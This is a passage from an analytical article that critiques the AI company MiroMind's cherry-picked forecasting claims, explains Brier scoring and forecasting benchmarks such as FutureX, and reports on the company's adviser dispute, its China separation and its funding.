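The full answer, which MiroMind added to the later version of the post, shows how the agent got its number. The user had supplied a model based on real interest rates, confidence in the dollar and geopolitical risk. The agent judged the first factor neutral or slightly bad for gold and the other two good. It then called a rise of "about 2–3%" plausible and picked 2.8%. That gives $5,181, which the agent rounded up to $5,185.

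The answer gives no reason to choose 2.8% over 2.2%. A rise of 2% would have given $5,141 and a rise of 3% $5,191, so the reasoning supports a range about $50 wide. The agent also noted that gold can easily move by several percent in 15 days, and the price had just risen by 5 or 6% in a week.

The precision must therefore be mostly luck. If gold's movements over 15 days have a standard deviation of 4%, or about $200, even a forecaster with a perfect central estimate would land within $4 of the price only about 1.6% of the time. Someone who made 100 separate forecasts like this would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one that close. The forecast is still some evidence that the agent got the direction right, but a coin toss would also get it right half the time.

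For the Super Bowl, the agent chose the bookmakers' favourite and openly said so. The Seahawks' odds were between +350 and +400. Odds of +350 mean that a $100 bet wins $350, so the bet breaks even if the team wins with probability

100 / (350 + 100) = 22%.

Odds of +400 imply a 20% chance. The agent put the chance at roughly 20 to 25% and cited a summary of prediction markets that gave the Seahawks 20.4%, ahead of the Los Angeles Rams at about 16%. The answer was sensible, but anyone who looked up the odds would have given the same one. By the agent's own estimate, the pick was at least three times as likely to be wrong as right.

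Lamar was the favourite in a similar sense, with nine Grammy nominations to Lady Gaga's seven and Bad Bunny's six. The agent gave no probability, and its definition of "dominate" would make the forecast hard to score. An artist had to lead in nominations, be well placed to win several major categories and have momentum, all of which were matters of record or opinion before the ceremony. A forecast that Lamar would win the most awards would have been easier to check.

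### Which model made them

All three events came before the release of 1.7 and H1, and in its post MiroMind credits the forecasts to "MiroThinker" without giving a version. MiroThinker 1.5 came out on 5 January, and MiroMind dates its blog post about it to 7 January, between the Super Bowl forecast and the Grammy forecast. Version 1.5 probably made the Grammy forecast and perhaps the Super Bowl one. An early copy of 1.7 or H1 could have made the gold forecast in February, but MiroMind doesn't say so.

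The forecasts may therefore show nothing about the systems the post announces. The post also links to copies of the answers on MiroMind's own website, so readers must trust the company about the dates. Publishing each forecast before the event would have removed that doubt.

### What would measure forecasting skill

MiroMind chose its three examples after it knew the results, and it doesn't say how many forecasts it chose from. If its agent had picked the favourite in 14 contests, and each favourite had a 22% chance of winning, it would be right about three times on average. Publishing only those three would make its record look perfect. MiroMind had advertised successes this way before. In 2025, Pandaily reported that the company had publicised correct forecasts of men's tennis rankings and of price levels for the cryptocurrency Solana.

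A fair test fixes the questions in advance, asks for probabilities and counts every answer. The usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here N is the number of questions, p_i is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Super Bowl forecast gave the Seahawks a 22% chance, so it scores (0.22 − 1)², or about 0.61, for their win. If they had lost, it would have scored (0.22 − 0)², or about 0.05. MiroMind counts the pick as a success, but it scores badly because a 22% chance means the event probably won't happen. A single result can't show whether 22% was the right number.

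Over many questions, good probabilities do earn a better score. In a hypothetical set of 100 contests, the favourites have a 22% chance of winning on average, and 22 of them win. In the table below, the forecaster with real insight gives 40 of the favourites a 40% chance, and 16 of those win. The other 60 get a 10% chance, and 6 of those win.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Certain that the favourite will win every time | 0.780 |
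| Says 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Repeats the bookmakers' 22% every time | 0.172 |
| Can tell strong favourites from weak ones | 0.150 |

Each of these forecasters could publish three winning favourites, and readers would have no way to tell them apart.

The comparison with the bookmakers is the most informative, because an agent that can search the web can copy their odds. Researchers often express this comparison as a Brier skill score, 1 − B/B_ref, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and B_ref is that of the reference forecast. The best forecaster in the table has a skill score of 1 − 0.150/0.172, or about 0.13, while an agent that copied the odds would score zero. It would typically take about 130 questions for the best forecaster's lead to reach two standard errors, so three questions would be far too few even if MiroMind had picked them at random.

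Several groups now run tests large enough to detect a difference of this size. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, with 173 bots and 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions and beat the best bots. OpenForecaster uses 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026, the same period as MiroMind's forecasts. Its agents can search only news articles published before each simulated date, so they can't look up the result.

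FutureSearch, which sells forecasting agents, has a test with 2,386 questions and a fixed collection of web pages. Its own agent leads with a score of 0.116, so FutureSearch has the same conflict of interest as MiroMind does with MiroEval. That score can't be compared with the ones in the table above, because some sets of questions are easier than others.

For a question like the gold price, the agent would have to give probabilities for a range of prices. An agent that put most of its probability close to $5,181 would score better than one that spread it from $4,600 to $5,600. MiroMind's agent named only one price, so nobody can tell how confident it was.

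### FutureX and the MiroFlow result

MiroMind has better evidence of forecasting ability from FutureX, a live benchmark that researchers at ByteDance and several universities created (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, *FutureX*, 2025). It tests agents on questions about events that haven't happened yet and grades the answers once the results are in. No web page can leak the answer to such a question, so FutureX avoids the main form of contamination in BrowseComp.

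MiroMind (2025) announced in a press release that MiroFlow, its agent software, rose from sixth place in August 2025 to first in September. The company couldn't tailor this outside test to its own strengths, so the result is stronger evidence than the three chosen forecasts.

The winning result is weak evidence about H1, however, because MiroFlow can also run other companies' models and the press release doesn't name the model used. The result also came six months before H1's release.

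In spring 2026, MiroFlow was still near the top of the results on Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* page, which lists several agent programs that all ran GPT-5.4.

| Agent program | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Milkyway | 60.9 |
| MiroFlow | 57.5 |
| MemEvolve + Flash-Searcher | 48.1 |
| AgentKB + Smolagents | 46.7 |
| Flash-Searcher | 45.3 |

MiroFlow came second overall and narrowly beat Milkyway on the last of the test's four levels, where each of the five programs had its lowest score. It finished more than nine points ahead of the third-place program, which suggests that MiroMind's software is good at forecasting. But one week of questions is a small sample, and a rival's model, GPT-5.4, did the reasoning. Running H1 on the same questions would show whether MiroMind's own models and verifiers forecast as well as MiroFlow does with GPT-5.4.

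### Jifeng Dai's departure

On 18 January 2026, MiroMind and its parent, Shanda Group, announced that Jifeng Dai, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would stop advising MiroMind immediately. *Strategic Realignment and Compliance Standards* (2026), published by MiroMind, presents this as part of a reorganisation in which MiroMind would concentrate on research in Singapore and other Shanda subsidiaries would build products for local markets.

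The statement calls Dai a technical adviser. Pandaily had reported that Dai co-led the team that released MiroMind's first open research agent in August 2025, which suggests a larger role.

Dai and the company give different reasons for the split. Dai told the *Washington Post* that MiroMind had caused the departure by trying to force a move overseas, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus*. Tianqiao Chen, MiroMind's founder, denied this, and Dai declined to comment to Bloomberg. In an internal notice from April, MiroMind wrote that Dai had offered to resign on 15 January and had negotiated terms for using the company's intellectual property and taking core members of its Chinese team, according to GMT8 Press' *Dispute over equity consideration?* (2026). Dai had not responded publicly to the notice at that time.

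Users have a practical reason to care how much of the team that built MiroThinker is still at MiroMind. If core members did leave in January, they left between the releases of 1.5 and 1.7, and other people may now maintain the published code.

### Separate operations and the end of service in China

In April, Chen told Bloomberg that MiroMind had separated its Chinese operations from its overseas ones. Staff may no longer share information or code across the border, and the company keeps transfers of people, data and assets to a minimum. Chen compared the decision to "cutting off our own limbs" but called it necessary.

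The background was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Chinese officials investigated the deal and ordered the companies to undo it on 27 April. They had contacted Chen's team in March, the month of H1's release. According to Chen, they warned against moving technology out of the country without approval, and MiroMind settled the matter by explaining its plans for the separation. The *Washington Post*, in a headline that Ben's Bites reproduced, reported instead that the authorities had "ordered" MiroMind not to send talent and research abroad.

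MiroMind then suspended its service in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau from 12 May. In an email to users, the company cited "business adjustments", offered refunds and data exports, and gave no date for resuming service, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*.

So most native readers of Chinese can no longer use MiroMind's service, though the company claims to lead the industry in searching the Chinese web. These readers are also the people best placed to check its BrowseComp-ZH answers. They can still run MiroThinker-1.7 if they have the files, because the Apache licence doesn't depend on the service, but they can't use H1.

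### Money and newer models

Chen has put $100 million into MiroMind, which had more than 60 scientists in April. Bloomberg reported that the company planned its first fundraising from outside investors for the second half of 2026, and that it was close to earning meaningful revenue from asset managers and energy infrastructure providers. No completed round seems to have been announced so far. Outside investors could demand evidence that the public hasn't seen, such as H1's question-by-question results or a full list of its forecasts, which would particularly interest asset managers.

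MiroMind doesn't seem to have released a newer model under its own name, and in late July it still described MiroThinker-1.7 as its latest on GitHub. The line seems to continue under the name Apodex. MiroThinker-H1, MiroMind 1.7-H1 and Apodex-0.7-H all appear to be the same system, so anyone looking for later results may have to search for all three names.
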